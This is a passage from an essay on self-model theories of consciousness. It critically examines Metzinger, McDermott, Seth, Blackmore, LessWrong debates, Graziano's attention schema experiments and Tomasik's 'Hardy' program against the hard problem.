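Metzinger explains the sense of self in the same way. An organism may also model its own body, emotions and thoughts, and if it can't recognise this self-model as a model, it feels that it is someone. He concludes that there are no selves, only organisms that mistake the content of a self-model for a thing. *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) compares waking up to a computer starting up its self-model because it needs one to control the body.

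His best-known evidence comes from people who have lost an arm and still feel it. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran treated a patient called Philip, whose missing arm had felt paralysed for years. Philip put his good arm into a box with an upright mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the missing one would have been, and tried to move both arms together. While he watched the reflection, he felt the missing arm move, and when he shut his eyes, it felt frozen again. Since there was no arm, what he felt must have depended on his brain's model of his body, and seeing the reflection was enough to change that model.

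The mirror box is strong evidence that a self-model shapes how one's body feels, but it doesn't explain why anything is felt. Metzinger takes an answer to that for granted when he says that adding a transparent self-model to a system that meets all the other conditions for experience will produce the experience of being a self. The question is whether those other conditions are enough for experience.

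Transparency is the condition that makes Metzinger's theory distinctive. He defines it as something being inaccessible "for subjective experience", which is circular. He also describes it as attention having no access to earlier processing, which avoids the circularity. But a navigation receiver that discards its raw signals can't inspect its earlier processing either. Metzinger can exclude the receiver because it has no unified model of the world. This gives him a principled way to say which systems have experience, but one can still sensibly ask why a unified model whose origins are hidden should be felt.

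### A robot that has to believe in its own experiences

In "A Computational Theory of Consciousness", a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott tries to show that the right kind of self-model would make a robot believe in felt qualities. He defines a model as a computational system that resembles something in some respect and helps to predict it. A self-model is one that a system uses to predict itself. This is not mysterious, since a computer that lists the furniture in an office has a simple self-model if it includes itself in the list.

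McDermott begins with free will, using the example of a robot next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot's model predicts that the bomb will destroy it unless it rolls away. The robot can't predict whether it will roll away, because its prediction is one of the causes of what it does, and it can't hold a complete model of itself that includes the model. It therefore has to treat its own next action as open, and it will believe that its decisions are exempt from causes even though they aren't. McDermott thinks this is all free will is.

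He then makes a similar argument about colour:

1. A robot has three colour filters like those in the human eye, and judges which colours are similar much as people do.
2. It has access to these judgements but not to what the filters detect, just as people can't find out about the pigments in their eyes by introspection.
3. Someone asks how it knows that a house in a picture is green. It can only answer that the house looks like other green things.
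4. The robot will therefore believe that green things share a quality that it can recognise but can't analyse.

This closely resembles what people believe about how green looks. Giving the robot access to its filter readings would only postpone the problem. If it could inspect them as strings of ones and zeros, it still could not explain how it told a one from a zero, except to say that ones seem "one-ish".

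McDermott says that a system has virtual consciousness if it depends on a self-model in which perceptions have felt qualities, some states are intrinsically better than others, and decisions are uncaused. He then claims that virtual consciousness and real consciousness are the same thing. On this view, a thermostat isn't conscious, but one that modelled itself as having sensations would be.

He admits that the evidence for this "doesn't actually exist yet", but he expects cognitive scientists eventually to explain every report of a sensation by describing the self-model behind it. Anyone who still believed in a separate process of consciousness would then have to say that the brain contains both the self-model and this process, and that the process plays no part in what people say about their sensations. This is a version of Rovelli's complaint about zombies, and Chalmers would answer it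 the same way.

McDermott also faces Levine's question of why a red traffic light looks the way it does and not the way a green one does. He answers that his theory doesn't and couldn't explain this, but that it does explain why people can't help believing in those qualities, "and therefore why there is nothing else to explain". This follows only if our belief is the only reason to think the qualities exist. McDermott compares a felt quality to a character in a book. Data in a robot can support a belief in green without being green, just as a book about Godzilla needn't be taller than a building. But Godzilla doesn't exist, whereas McDermott insists that consciousness is real and only lacks some of the properties people thought it had. If the felt quality of green is like Godzilla, his view is a form of illusionism, and if it is real, the comparison doesn't help him.

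### Seth's controlled hallucination

The neuroscientist Anil Seth applies predictive processing to experience more directly. In *On 'Being You'*, he told Bright that he thinks people experience the content of the brain's predictions, and that sensory signals serve mainly to correct them. He calls perception a "controlled hallucination" because the brain generates it and the signals keep it close to the real world. The light that leaves reflect has no colour in itself, for example, and the brain produces a vast range of colours from three kinds of response to it. Seth thinks the self is another perception, made of predictions that help to regulate the body. This is why researchers can alter which body a person seems to own by changing the sensory feedback from it.

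Seth doesn't offer this as a solution to the hard problem. In his interview with Sobrado (2024), *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, he said that the predictive framework "does not tell you why a thing is conscious", though it might explain why seeing red differs from feeling pain. He wants researchers to work on what he calls the real problem, which is to explain, predict and control the features of experience by finding out what happens in brains and bodies. He hopes the hard problem will then seem less and less mysterious until it disappears, as vitalism did. He would call this dissolving the problem rather than solving it. In the abstract of a paper on a related theory of world models, Safron (2022) likewise describes the work as "not quite solving the Hard problem".

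Someone could accept all of this and still believe in the explanatory gap. An account of how predictions about a tomato differ from predictions about an injured hand would explain many of the differences between seeing red and feeling pain, and Chalmers wouldn't object to that. The comparison with vitalism is weaker. If Chalmers is right about the vitalists, vitalism disappeared because biologists answered its question, and Seth doesn't claim to answer the question about experience. He predicts that people will be less puzzled by it, which may well happen, but people sometimes stop asking a question because they have become used to it.

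Thompson objects to treating experience as nothing but the content of the brain's model, though not to predictive processing as a theory of what the brain contributes to perception. He thinks that a whole animal perceives, through its relation to its surroundings, and he compares looking for perception inside the brain to thinking that flying happens inside a bird's wings. Dreams are the obvious difficulty for him, because a sleeping person experiences a world while having very little contact with the real one. Metzinger reports the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás's idea that waking life is "online dreaming", a dreamlike state that sensory input constrains. Dreams suggest that brain activity can be enough for an experience while it is happening, though Thompson can answer that nobody dreams without having first lived in a world.

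A harder question for Seth is which predictions are experiences. Brains predict many things that nobody feels, such as the body's need for a slightly higher heart rate. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would rule out the navigation receiver as conscious. But that requirement wouldn't separate felt from unfelt predictions within one living brain.

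### What it is like to be a model

The psychologist Susan Blackmore thinks that all of the brain's models are conscious, so she sees no need to separate conscious models from unconscious ones. She believes researchers went wrong by accepting Nagel's question, which assumes that a bat is the kind of thing that has experiences. In *What is it like to be a predictive mental model*, Blackmore (2025) proposes asking instead what it is like to be a bat's model of the world. She answers, "It is like whatever a model describes." In her view, it is never like anything to be a bat or a person, and people think they have experiences because one of the models in their brains is a complicated, long-lasting model of a self. She says this view leaves no explanatory gap.

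Blackmore's definition fails the circularity test. "What it is like" is Nagel's phrase for experience, so she has told us which things have experiences without telling us what it is to have one. The word "describes" doesn't supply the missing explanation. Suppose a bat finds a moth by listening to echoes while a person watches the same moth by moonlight, and each brain builds a model of a moth flying left two metres away. If what it is like depended only on the content the models share, it would be the same for both, and Nagel asked about the bat because he thought it would be different. Blackmore can reply that the models also describe different details, since only the person's model describes colours. But a model might describe colours by recording how surfaces reflect light, which doesn't tell anybody how red looks. If instead it describes how red looks, experience is already part of the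 description.

The relocation test is no easier for Blackmore to pass. Someone who used to ask why brain activity is like anything for a person can now ask why building a model is like anything for the model. The brain's estimate that a chair is 190 cm away is a model, and it is hard to see why there should be something it is like to be that estimate. Blackmore thinks the gap appears only when people treat physical objects as conscious, but a model in a brain is a pattern of activity in neurons, and the same question applies to that pattern. She might answer that being a model and having an experience are the same thing, but that would be an identity claim, which needs evidence.

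Her view also counts far more things as experience than people usually do. Closer To Truth's *Blackmore's "It's All Models"* calls it a kind of panpsychism (the view that experience is everywhere in nature) about mental models. Early stages of vision presumably model Schwitzgebel's masked display briefly, so on Blackmore's view there is something it is like to be that model, even though the person seems to experience nothing. The same applies to any model in a computer.

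Blackmore answers that no process in the brain is really unconscious. People call a model "conscious" when it is linked to their current self-model and "unconscious" when it isn't. A model that becomes linked to the self-model seems to enter consciousness, but the experience already existed without anyone having it. The models in a computer are similar, because they vanish as soon as they have influenced some other process. She thinks it is like something to be one of them, but not like anything a human being would recognise.

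This explains why people would deny having experienced the masked display even if Blackmore were right, so the display doesn't refute her. It also means that no report could support her claim about unlinked models. Someone could use the same argument to defend the view that liver cells have experiences, since those cells aren't linked to the self-model either.

In another abstract, *What is it like to be artificially intelligent?*, Blackmore (2025) seems less willing to attribute experience to machines. She says that chatbots and programs that play chess or Go don't model themselves or their surroundings in real time, but that the systems in driverless cars and robots may. She doubts that this is enough for "sentient models", because much animal sentience depends on a wet body in which hormones alter how the body models itself. If "sentient" means able to have experiences, then being a model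 isn't enough for experience and her definition is wrong. She probably means something closer to having emotions as animals do, in which case her definition still implies that the driverless car's models have experiences, though very strange ones.

### Redefining "feel"

*Why Does It Feel Like Something?*, an article posted on the online forum LessWrong in April 2025 and originally titled "Debunking the Hard Problem", identifies consciousness with a predictive self-model in operation. On this account, pain consists of urgent prediction errors that signal harm to the body, draw attention and help the person learn what to avoid. The desperate need for air registers rising carbon dioxide and makes the person breathe. The feel of each state is its "functional signature" in the self-model. People don't feel their livers cleaning the blood, because no decision of theirs would make the liver work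 better.

That last point is a strength, since it gives a reason for counting some processes in the body as experiences and not others. But one reader complained that the article never explained why anything feels like something. The author replied that this was like asking why high kinetic energy feels hot. Kinetic energy doesn't feel hot, the author said, because heat is just how the brain models signals from temperature receptors.

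Another reader answered that we know why fast molecules raise the reading on a thermometer, but not why they feel hot to a person when they presumably don't feel hot to the thermometer. The reader accused the author of "redefining the word 'feel'" and said the same had happened to "sensation". That word used to mean something a person feels, but as scientists worked out the mechanisms of the sense organs, it came to mean those mechanisms. Nobody had explained the feeling, so philosophers revived the word "quale" for what "sensation" no longer covered.

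The author accepted this risk but said that the article proposed an identity. On this hypothesis, the feeling is the functional signature in the self-model, and "feel" isn't "just a label slapped on after describing the mechanism". A thermometer would feel nothing because it has no complex self-model.

The reader's history is slightly oversimplified, because many people still use "sensation" for something felt. But the word's meaning does sometimes shift. McDermott, for instance, defines a sensation as a perceptual event as represented in a robot's self-model. He argues separately for equating this with real sensation, but if one forgets that argument, the definition alone seems to establish that the two are the same.

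The author's answer succeeds as a defence against the charge of redefinition, because an identity leaves "feel" with its ordinary meaning. But, as with the global workspace, this means the question can't be dissolved by definition, and the identity needs separate support. The article's reasons mostly concern why pain is useful, and they would be just as good if the feeling only accompanied the process instead of being identical to it. The original title therefore claimed too much, and the author came close to admitting this by changing it.

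The discussion also included a demand for a theory that could derive a feeling from a brain state by some principle, without relying on a table of known correlations. Such a theory would have let Mary discover in her black-and-white room what red is like. The author conceded that nobody has yet worked out why a particular function has the feeling it does. Block would say that identities don't need explanations of this kind, so the concession doesn't refute the article, but it leaves the explanatory gap that Levine described.

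Another objection is that the definition is too narrow, because babies probably have feelings but probably don't have a self-model. A defender could reply that even a newborn's brain has a simple model of its body. This may be true, but the simpler a self-model is allowed to be, the harder it is to exclude McDermott's furniture-counting computer.

A similar argument took place under another LessWrong post, *Thou art rainbow*, which compares consciousness to a rainbow. A rainbow is real and follows physical laws, but it isn't a solid arch in the sky. The post likewise treats experience as the way self-modelling appears from the inside. A reader asked why something that models itself should have any feelings. The author answered that to represent a state as felt "just is to have the feeling", and that separating the two is a dualist mistake. This can't be true of all representations, because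 a hospital form can represent a patient's pain as severe without feeling any pain. The author would have to say which representations are feelings. The proposed candidates, such as representations in a self-model that can't inspect its own workings, raise the question of why those are felt. Asking it doesn't require dualism, since type-B materialists also accept that the concepts of representation and feeling are different.

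### Anaesthesia, lucid dreams and meditation

Blackmore wants neuroscientists to stop looking for the brain activity that produces consciousness and to study how models change when people go under anaesthetic, dream or meditate. We can learn a good deal from this research about which models accompany which experiences. According to Seth, anaesthesia disrupts communication between brain regions and makes activity follow the brain's wiring more closely. His laboratory and colleagues at Imperial College London found that psychedelic drugs increase the diversity of brain activity, the opposite of what happens under anaesthesia.

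Results like these can't test whether all models are conscious. Suppose an anaesthetised patient's brain keeps predicting simple sounds while its larger models of the world and the self break down. Most researchers would say the patient experiences nothing. Blackmore has to say there is still something it is like to be the remaining models, although the patient isn't aware of it. Both sides would expect the same recordings during the operation and the same report from the patient afterwards.

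Lucid dreams, in which people realise that they are dreaming, raise a different problem. According to Closer To Truth, self-modelling weakens greatly in deep sleep and strengthens when a dream becomes lucid, and Blackmore thinks that this explains the feeling of waking up inside the dream. That explanation of the feeling is plausible, but ordinary dreams are often vivid before the dreamer realises they are dreaming, so the return of a strong self-model can't be what makes dreams experiences.

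Meditation may help decide between the versions. In Blackmore's account, meditators gradually let go of the brain's more abstract predictions until the sense of self dissolves and experience continues without it. If that is accurate, theories on which all experience requires a self-model are wrong, including McDermott's and the one in *Why Does It Feel Like Something?* Metzinger's selfless form of consciousness and Blackmore's own view would both fit the reports. But meditators describe these states from memory, once the self-model has returned, and a defender of McDermott could say that a weak self-model was there throughout. Brain recordings made during meditation could strengthen or weaken that reply.

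Meditators' conclusions about the nature of consciousness are much less helpful. Blackmore says long practice can lead people to feel directly that all experience is models, with no separation between self and world. One reader of *Thou art rainbow* had the impression that meditation more often strengthens the belief that consciousness is a basic part of reality. In *Splendor and misery of self-models*, Metzinger (2018) gives a reason to be cautious about both convictions. He says an intuition takes the form "I just know x", and people have no access to what caused it. He still thinks philosophers should discuss altered states, partly because doing so changes the intuitions they reason from. His warning applies equally to the intuition that no brain process could be a feeling. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that intuition comes from a model the brain builds of its own attention.

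## Consciousness as the brain's model of its own attention

Graziano and Sabine Kastner first proposed the attention schema theory in 2011 to explain why people say they are conscious. Like Metzinger and McDermott, Graziano looks for the explanation in a model that the brain builds of itself. He is more specific than they are about what the model describes, which is the brain's own attention, and his laboratory has tested several consequences of the idea.

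### From attention to "I have an experience of it"

Neuroscientists use "attention" to mean a competition between signals in the brain, whereas in everyday speech it means a narrow focus within a wider field of awareness. When someone attends to an apple, the neurons that represent it respond more strongly, those that represent the cup beside it respond more weakly, and the apple's signals gain more influence over memory, decisions and speech. A person can divide attention among several things, including thoughts.

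Graziano borrows from engineering the principle that a controller works better if it has a model of the thing it controls. The brain controls the arm using an arm schema, a constantly updated description of the arm's size, joints and position. The schema is how people know where their arms are with their eyes shut, and when it persists after an arm is lost, it produces a phantom limb like Philip's. Graziano thinks the brain controls attention in the same way, using a simplified description of it that he calls the attention schema.

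Suppose someone looks at an apple and says, "There's a red apple, and I have an experience of it." According to the theory, this happens in five steps:

1. Signals about the apple win the competition for attention.
2. The visual system builds a model of the apple, which describes something round and red in a certain place.
3. Another system builds a model of the attention that is now on the apple.
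4. The parts of the brain that handle thought receive information from both models, and can't change either of them at will.
5. The speech system puts the information into words. "There's a red apple" expresses the first model, and "I have an experience of it" expresses the second.

Graziano (2019) argues in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* that something like the third step has to exist, because nobody can make a claim unless the brain contains the information the claim is based on. Information about the apple isn't enough, as blindsight shows.

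This argument shows that the brain must represent experience somehow, but not that the representation is a model of attention. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) looks for the real thing that the model describes, as a scientist might work out which limb an arm schema describes. The real thing must be able to affect neurons, roughly resemble experience as people describe it, and change when their reports of experience change. He thinks attention meets all three conditions. For example, drivers who say they weren't conscious of a road sign almost certainly weren't attending to it. Chalmers had suggested that people might instead have a general schema for representation. Graziano answered that the brain represents many things that people never report experiencing, whereas reports of experience follow attention closely.

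### Why the described thing seems non-physical

A complete scientific description of attention would include neurons, synapses, the pathways between brain regions, and the differences between kinds of attention. A brain doesn't need these details to keep track of what it is attending to, just as it can move an arm without a description of the arm's blood vessels. Graziano imagines removing them one by one. What remains is a description of something inside the person that can take hold of an apple or of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4. When it takes hold of a thing, the person understands that thing, finds it vivid, and can act on it and remember it. The description leaves out what the something inside is made of, so a person who relies on it will report an experience with no physical substance.

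The philosopher François Kammerer objects that if the schema merely omits the physical details, people should think that consciousness has a weight and a size that nobody has measured yet, but they tend to think that it has neither. Graziano answers with the example of a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the tap includes its place, pressure and duration but not its taste. People don't conclude that the tap has an undiscovered flavour, because taste seems irrelevant to touch. He thinks physical properties seem irrelevant to consciousness in the same way. The exception is location. The schema places attention roughly inside the body, so people imagine something like a ghost that lives there.

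This probably explains why people don't ask how much their awareness weighs, but it is less clear that it explains the hard problem. Weight is also irrelevant to a promise, yet nobody thinks promises will resist scientific explanation. Graziano could reply that awareness, unlike a promise, seems to sit inside us and make things happen.

Graziano also offers an explanation for why people who understand his theory still believe in a non-physical experience. A girl pretending to be a puppy knows she is a girl because her body schema, eyesight and memories all show it. If someone could alter all of these to fit a puppy, she would be certain she was one. If a friend then pointed out that puppies don't understand English, she might accept the argument and still feel like a puppy. Graziano thinks everyone is in this position about consciousness, because argument can change a person's opinions but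 not their attention schema.

### Attention that people can't control

If awareness of an object depends on the schema, anyone who attends to an object without being aware of it has a gap in the schema and should have trouble controlling that attention. Attention without awareness does occur, and Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, count the theory's allowing for it as an advantage, since any model in the brain can fail to match the thing it models.

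Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, created these cases on a screen. A white spot appeared to the left or right for a twentieth of a second, followed by two rings, one on each side. People said they had seen the spot on 80% of trials when the rings began 100 milliseconds after it, and on 30% when the rings began after 50 milliseconds. A tilted line then appeared in one of the rings, and people had to say quickly which way it leaned. People answer faster if their attention is already in the right place, so the researchers measured how much attention the spot had drawn by how much longer people took when the line was on the side opposite the spot.

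The researchers made three predictions by analogy with what happens when a person lacks a good model of their arm. The arm wobbles, is slow to leave a position it shouldn't be in, and gives way more easily when pushed.

In the first experiment, with 75 people, attention stayed fairly steady for about 600 milliseconds when they could see the spot, but rose and fell when they couldn't. In the second, another 75 people didn't have to say whether they had seen the spot, so it was irrelevant to their task. People usually avoid the location of an irrelevant spot for a moment, and these participants did so about half a second after a visible one. After an invisible one, their attention only faded. The third experiment tested 26 people with a faint dot and no rings. The dot's contrast affected attention more when people were sure they hadn't seen it than when they were sure they had.

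All three results matched the predictions. Awareness also wasn't just more attention, because the total amount of attention was about the same with and without awareness, and at one moment an unseen spot drew more attention than a visible one. Webb and colleagues argue that people deciding how to respond to a spot they see could explain the first result but not the others, since avoiding the spot is automatic and 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision.

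Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, tested whether people are better at shifting attention away from a cue when they are aware of it. On 70% of trials, the target appeared slightly to one particular side of the cue, so shifting attention to that side helped. People who saw the cue made the shift even if they hadn't noticed the rule. People who didn't see the cue were still faster when the target appeared where the cue had been, but were worse at making the shift. The theory predicts this because moving attention away from the cue requires a model of the attention on the cue, but doesn't require attending to the rule.

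These experiments are good evidence that whatever lies behind the report "I saw it" helps people control their attention. A model of attention would explain this, though Webb and colleagues say their results don't prove the theory. The results don't support the further claim that the model is the experience. The researchers could measure awareness only by asking people what they had seen. Someone who thinks experience is more than any model can accept every result, and might even say that the experience itself steadied the attention.

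### The temporoparietal junction

In *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention*, Webb, Igelström and colleagues (2016) repeated the task with 25 people in a brain scanner. They looked for areas that were more active when people saw the spot than when they didn't, even though it drew about the same attention either way. The largest difference was in the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of each side of the brain. The main cluster there, on the left, was more than eight times the size of the largest cluster anywhere else. The intraparietal sulcus, a nearby region that helps to control attention, showed no significant difference.

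Critics objected that attention might not have been equal. The spot slowed responses on the other side by 25 milliseconds when people could see it and by 17 milliseconds when they couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study of 25 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, Graziano (2018) agreed that the match was only approximate. He replied that some people had paid more attention to the visible spot and others to the invisible one, and that this variation was unrelated to activity in the networks he was interested in. He also pointed out that damage to the area often causes hemispatial neglect, in which people lose awareness of one side of the world.

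The temporoparietal junction also helps people understand one another, which fits Graziano's view that the brain uses similar models for its own attention and for other people's. In *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) had people read stories in which they or someone else either chose to look at an object or had their attention caught by it. Activity patterns in the left temporoparietal junction differed between the two kinds of attention.

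These studies make it plausible that the brain represents attention, and they suggest roughly where. They don't show that the representation produces experience, since most theories predict that some part of the brain will be more active when a person sees something.

### An agent that catches a ball

The scans couldn't show whether a model of attention would be useful to the system that has one. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested this by training a small neural network on a simple game. A ball falls through a ten-by-ten grid, and the network has to catch it with a paddle. Random noise hides the ball everywhere except inside a three-by-three square, which acts as a spotlight of attention. The network moves both the spotlight and the paddle. Its attention schema is a second grid that shows only where the spotlight is.

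The network gains half a point for each of the ten steps on which the spotlight covers the ball, and loses half a point for each of the others. If the spotlight covers the ball on *k* steps, the score is

0.5*k* − 0.5(10 − *k*) = *k* − 5

so the maximum is 5. After 150,000 games, networks with a schema scored about 3.5, which means that they kept the ball in the spotlight on 8.5 steps out of 10 on average. Networks that never had a schema scored about 0.4, or 5.4 steps out of 10. When the researchers trained a network with a schema and then turned the schema off, its performance fell sharply.

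A network without a schema could in principle have located its spotlight, because the spotlight was the only patch without noise. The result therefore shows that a ready-made model can make attention much easier to control, but not that a model is necessary. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a network that was larger or had more training might have managed without a model. They also supplied the schema themselves, so the experiment can't show that brains have developed one.

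*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that schemas help networks with social tasks too. Networks with a schema were better at classifying what other networks were attending to, and pairs of networks did better at painting a scene together. Making the networks more complex did not produce the same improvement.

There is fairly good evidence that an attention schema would be useful, and reasonable evidence that people have something like one. Whether the schema has anything to do with experience depends on an argument about what awareness is, and Graziano's theory is less clear on that point.

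### Is awareness the schema, or what the schema describes?

Chalmers asked whether awareness, in Graziano's theory, is the attention schema itself or something the schema refers to. Graziano has written in support of both answers. With Webb and Kean he wrote that "awareness is the internal model of attention". But *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016) quotes his 2013 book as saying that "awareness exists only as a simulation", which suggests that the schema depicts something unreal. Chrisley and Sloman find the theory hard to classify.

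If awareness is the schema, we can define it without circularity as the description that a system uses to control its attention. It is harder to explain what people report. Graziano's schema depicts attention as making things "vivid". If "vivid" means only that the signals are strong, we still need to know why a description of strong signals leads people to say that seeing red feels like something. If it means that things are felt, the explanation relies on the idea of experience again.

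This reading also fails the relocation test, because we can still ask why a description of attention should be felt, just as we could with Blackmore's models. The question is vivid for the ball-catching network, whose schema is a grid of a hundred cells. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" when asked whether the network is conscious, because it has a simple version of some of the information that makes people believe they are conscious. Anyone who thought awareness was simply an attention schema should have answered yes.

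If awareness is instead what the schema describes, an insubstantial something that takes hold of objects, then it doesn't exist, because nothing in the brain fits that description. Asking why awareness accompanies the schema then makes no sense, so the theory passes the relocation test. The only thing left to explain is why people are convinced that they have experiences. But the theory then denies the existence of what the hard problem is about.

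Chrisley and Sloman mention a circularity worry that affects this second reading. If consciousness is a hallucination, someone must be having it, and it seems that only a conscious subject can. Graziano largely avoids this by discussing what people claim and what information their brains contain, since a machine can contain false information about itself without experiencing anything. But he then has to assume that explaining the claims leaves nothing else to explain, which is what Chalmers and Dennett disagree about.

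Graziano's experiments show that attention can occur without awareness, because people attended to spots that they said they hadn't seen. This rules out the view that awareness is attention under a misleading description, which his frequent remark that consciousness is a caricature of something real might suggest. Wilterson and colleagues give the most careful definition. A person is conscious of an object when the person is processing it, at least some of the person's attention is on it, and the schema depicts that attention. This definition does well on scope. It excludes Schwitzgebel's masked display because the schema doesn't depict the attention that the display attracts. It also leaves room for animals, and Graziano thinks that mammals, birds and possibly reptiles have a schema. But it has the same trouble with relocation as the first reading.

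### An engineering theory

Graziano replies to Chalmers by calling his own theory an engineering theory, not a philosophical one. Just as engineers can explain how a car drives, he wants to explain how a brain comes to claim that it is conscious, "without having to explain what consciousness itself is". In 2019 he thought the theory might not fit neatly under illusionism, because illusionists seem to ask how the brain generates an illusion, while he wanted to ask only how it makes claims.

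By 2024 he was calling it the only openly illusionist theory in cognitive neuroscience. *Illusionism Big and Small* presents it as one of six hypotheses about what lies behind people's claims to be conscious. The six candidates are a non-physical mind, nothing at all, integrated information, the global workspace, attention, and a combination of the last three. He rejects the second because evolution is unlikely to have given nearly everyone a detailed model of nothing. He favours the combination because attention binds an object's features together and also brings information into the workspace.

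The article also answers Chalmers's question more bluntly, calling the question of where consciousness resides "poorly formulated". Graziano thinks looking for the part of the brain that contains consciousness is as mistaken as looking for the part of a car that contains its driving.

This position is consistent, but a theory of why people make claims about experience answers one of Chalmers's easy problems, and it could be completely right even if the hard problem is real. The comparison with a car, like Pigliucci's with the heart, assumes that experience is something a system does.

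### Could the schema operate unfelt?

A critic can therefore accept all five steps, from the apple to the spoken sentence, and say that they could have happened without any feeling. Nothing in the description of the schema rules this out. Graziano denies that people become conscious of the schema, and Wilterson and colleagues say that it isn't "a magic receptacle" that makes information conscious.

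Graziano (2021), in *Understanding consciousness*, answers that the objection that there is a feeling left to explain comes from the attention schema, the brain's model of its own attention. The critic is sure there is such a feeling and, if asked how they know, will say they can feel it. Graziano thinks this amounts to "I know I have it because I have it". The critic's certainty, like any other, has to come from information in the brain, and a brain with an attention schema would contain that information whether or not it was accurate.

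Graziano uses blood flow to argue that having something in the brain is not enough for knowing about it. Blood flows through the brain in a complicated pattern, but nobody can introspect the pattern, because the brain doesn't translate it into information that people can think or talk about. For a feeling to explain why we say we have it, it must affect neurons, as light affects the cells of the retina. Nobody has found neurons that detect feelings.

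This is a serious problem for those who believe experience is non-physical, and it resembles Rovelli's complaint about zombies. Chalmers can again reply that people's evidence for their experience is the experience itself. Type-B materialists have an easier answer. If a feeling is a brain process, it affects neurons as other brain processes do, so no special detector is needed. Graziano writes that the only options now are "magic and illusionism", but this omits type-B materialism.

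Graziano's answer also explains less than it seems to, because showing that a belief comes from a model does not by itself show that the belief is false. In his own example, a visual model explains why a person believes that there is an apple, and there is an apple. He adds that the brain's models are always simplified, but the brain's model of the arm omits the bones and still correctly represents that there is an arm.

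Part of the answer can be tested. If people's belief in a non-physical experience comes from the attention schema, disrupting the schema should weaken that belief. In the experiments with spots, people reported only what they had seen, so the results don't test this. An artificial system might provide a clearer test. Wilterson and Graziano only imagined what their network would say about its spotlight if it could talk. Researchers could build a network that can report on its own states, train it without any human writing about consciousness, and see whether it describes something insubstantial inside itself that takes hold of objects. If it did so only with a schema, that would be strong evidence that the schema produces such beliefs. If it did so both with and without a schema, or in neither case, Graziano would have to look for another source of the beliefs.

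No result of this kind would show whether the schema is felt. A critic would say that the machine talks about experience without having any, and Graziano would reply that the critic is in the same position. He also expects people to keep finding his theory incomplete even if it is true, just as the girl would keep feeling like a puppy, so he can't treat their dissatisfaction as evidence for or against it.

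## A program that reports experiences, and the view that experience is an illusion

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and machines, posted a short Python program on his website, Reducing Suffering. The program reports that it sees a colour, that seeing the colour feels like something, and that it is puzzled about why. It has no attention schema, and no part of it is hard to understand.

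### How the program works

Tomasik and Muehlhauser, in *Hard-problem agent*, annotate the code, which calls its agent Hardy. One run goes like this:

1. The program picks a random wavelength of light, such as 662 nanometres.
2. It converts the wavelength into a two-digit code, which stands in for a pattern of firing neurons. Red light becomes 00, green 01, blue 10 and purple 11.
3. It looks up the word stored with 00 and prints that it sees red.
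4. It looks up an association stored with 00 and prints that red reminds it of firetrucks.
5. It prints the question of whether it feels like something to see red, runs a check, and prints "yes".
6. It prints that it can't see why this should feel like anything, and that it is off to read more David Chalmers.

The check in the fifth step requires that there is a code, that thinking is going on, and that the stimulus belongs to the agent. Tomasik set the second and third conditions permanently to "true", so the answer is "yes" whenever there is a code. The codes leave out wavelengths from 571 to 619 nanometres, which people see as yellow and orange, so on about 13% of runs the program prints that it sees "invisible", that this reminds it of radio waves, and that it is sorry.

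Hardy has no routine for examining its own codes, so its printed report includes the word "red" but never the code 00. Tomasik thinks people are in a similar position, and that when they call the look of red indescribable, they are describing, as best they can, neural codes that they can't analyse. He compares these codes to "gensyms" in the programming language Lisp, which are symbols that a program can tell apart but can't break down.

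Every step in a run of Tomasik's program, Hardy, can be fully explained, so a system can report a mysterious feeling without containing anything mysterious. This is worth knowing, but it is easy to get a computer to print a sentence, and Tomasik typed in Hardy's puzzled lines himself. Hardy would print them even if it could list every code it used, whereas McDermott's robot was supposed to come to believe in felt qualities because of what it couldn't find out about itself. Hardy only repeats what puzzled people write, so a full history of its words would have to mention those people, and their puzzlement is what needs explaining. Tomasik says he only wanted to convey the gist of an idea.

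Tomasik also uses Hardy to discuss whether green might look to one person the way blue looks to another. Suppose someone wants to swap Hardy's green and blue. Swapping only the codes makes no important difference, because the codes were arbitrary. If the words change too, the program will say that "green" reminds it of the ocean. If the associations change as well, it will mistake light from grass for light from the sea. Tomasik concludes that there is nothing else to swap, and that a colour perception is just the set of operations that process the colour. This is true of Hardy, but Hardy was built with only codes, words and associations, so it can't show whether people have anything more.

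Tomasik admitted that the program doesn't explain what thoughts are. In *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) wrote that with most philosophical confusions we can recognise that an intuition conflicts with what we know, but with consciousness we are asking what "feeling an intuition" is. He set out his doubts as a dialogue between two sides of himself, Intuition and Reductionism. Reductionism dismisses people's ideas about free will as mere feelings, and Intuition answers that feelings themselves can't be dismissed this way.

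### Is this rock a table?

Tomasik's main answer to the hard problem is about definitions. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock on a beach is really a table when picnickers put their food on it. Someone who knows the rock's shape and how people use it has nothing left to discover, and can only decide whether to call it a table. Tomasik imagines a philosopher with a "hard problem of tableness", who accepts that the thing in the dining room has legs, a flat top and plates on it, but wants to know where its tableness comes from.

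Since Tomasik mainly wants to know whose suffering to prevent, he defines a conscious emotion as a physical operation that he cares about morally. On this definition, asking whether insects suffer means asking whether what happens in their brains is similar enough to human suffering for us to decide to care about it. Most people, however, want to know whether something hurts an insect before they decide whether to care. Tomasik's friend Adriano Mannino raised a related objection that if someone started to call pain behaviour "pleasure behaviour", we would not simply conclude that they used words differently. Tomasik answers that such words carry an ethical judgement, and that the real disagreement is about how to treat the creature. But two people can agree to handle fish gently, just in case, and still disagree about whether a hook hurts them.

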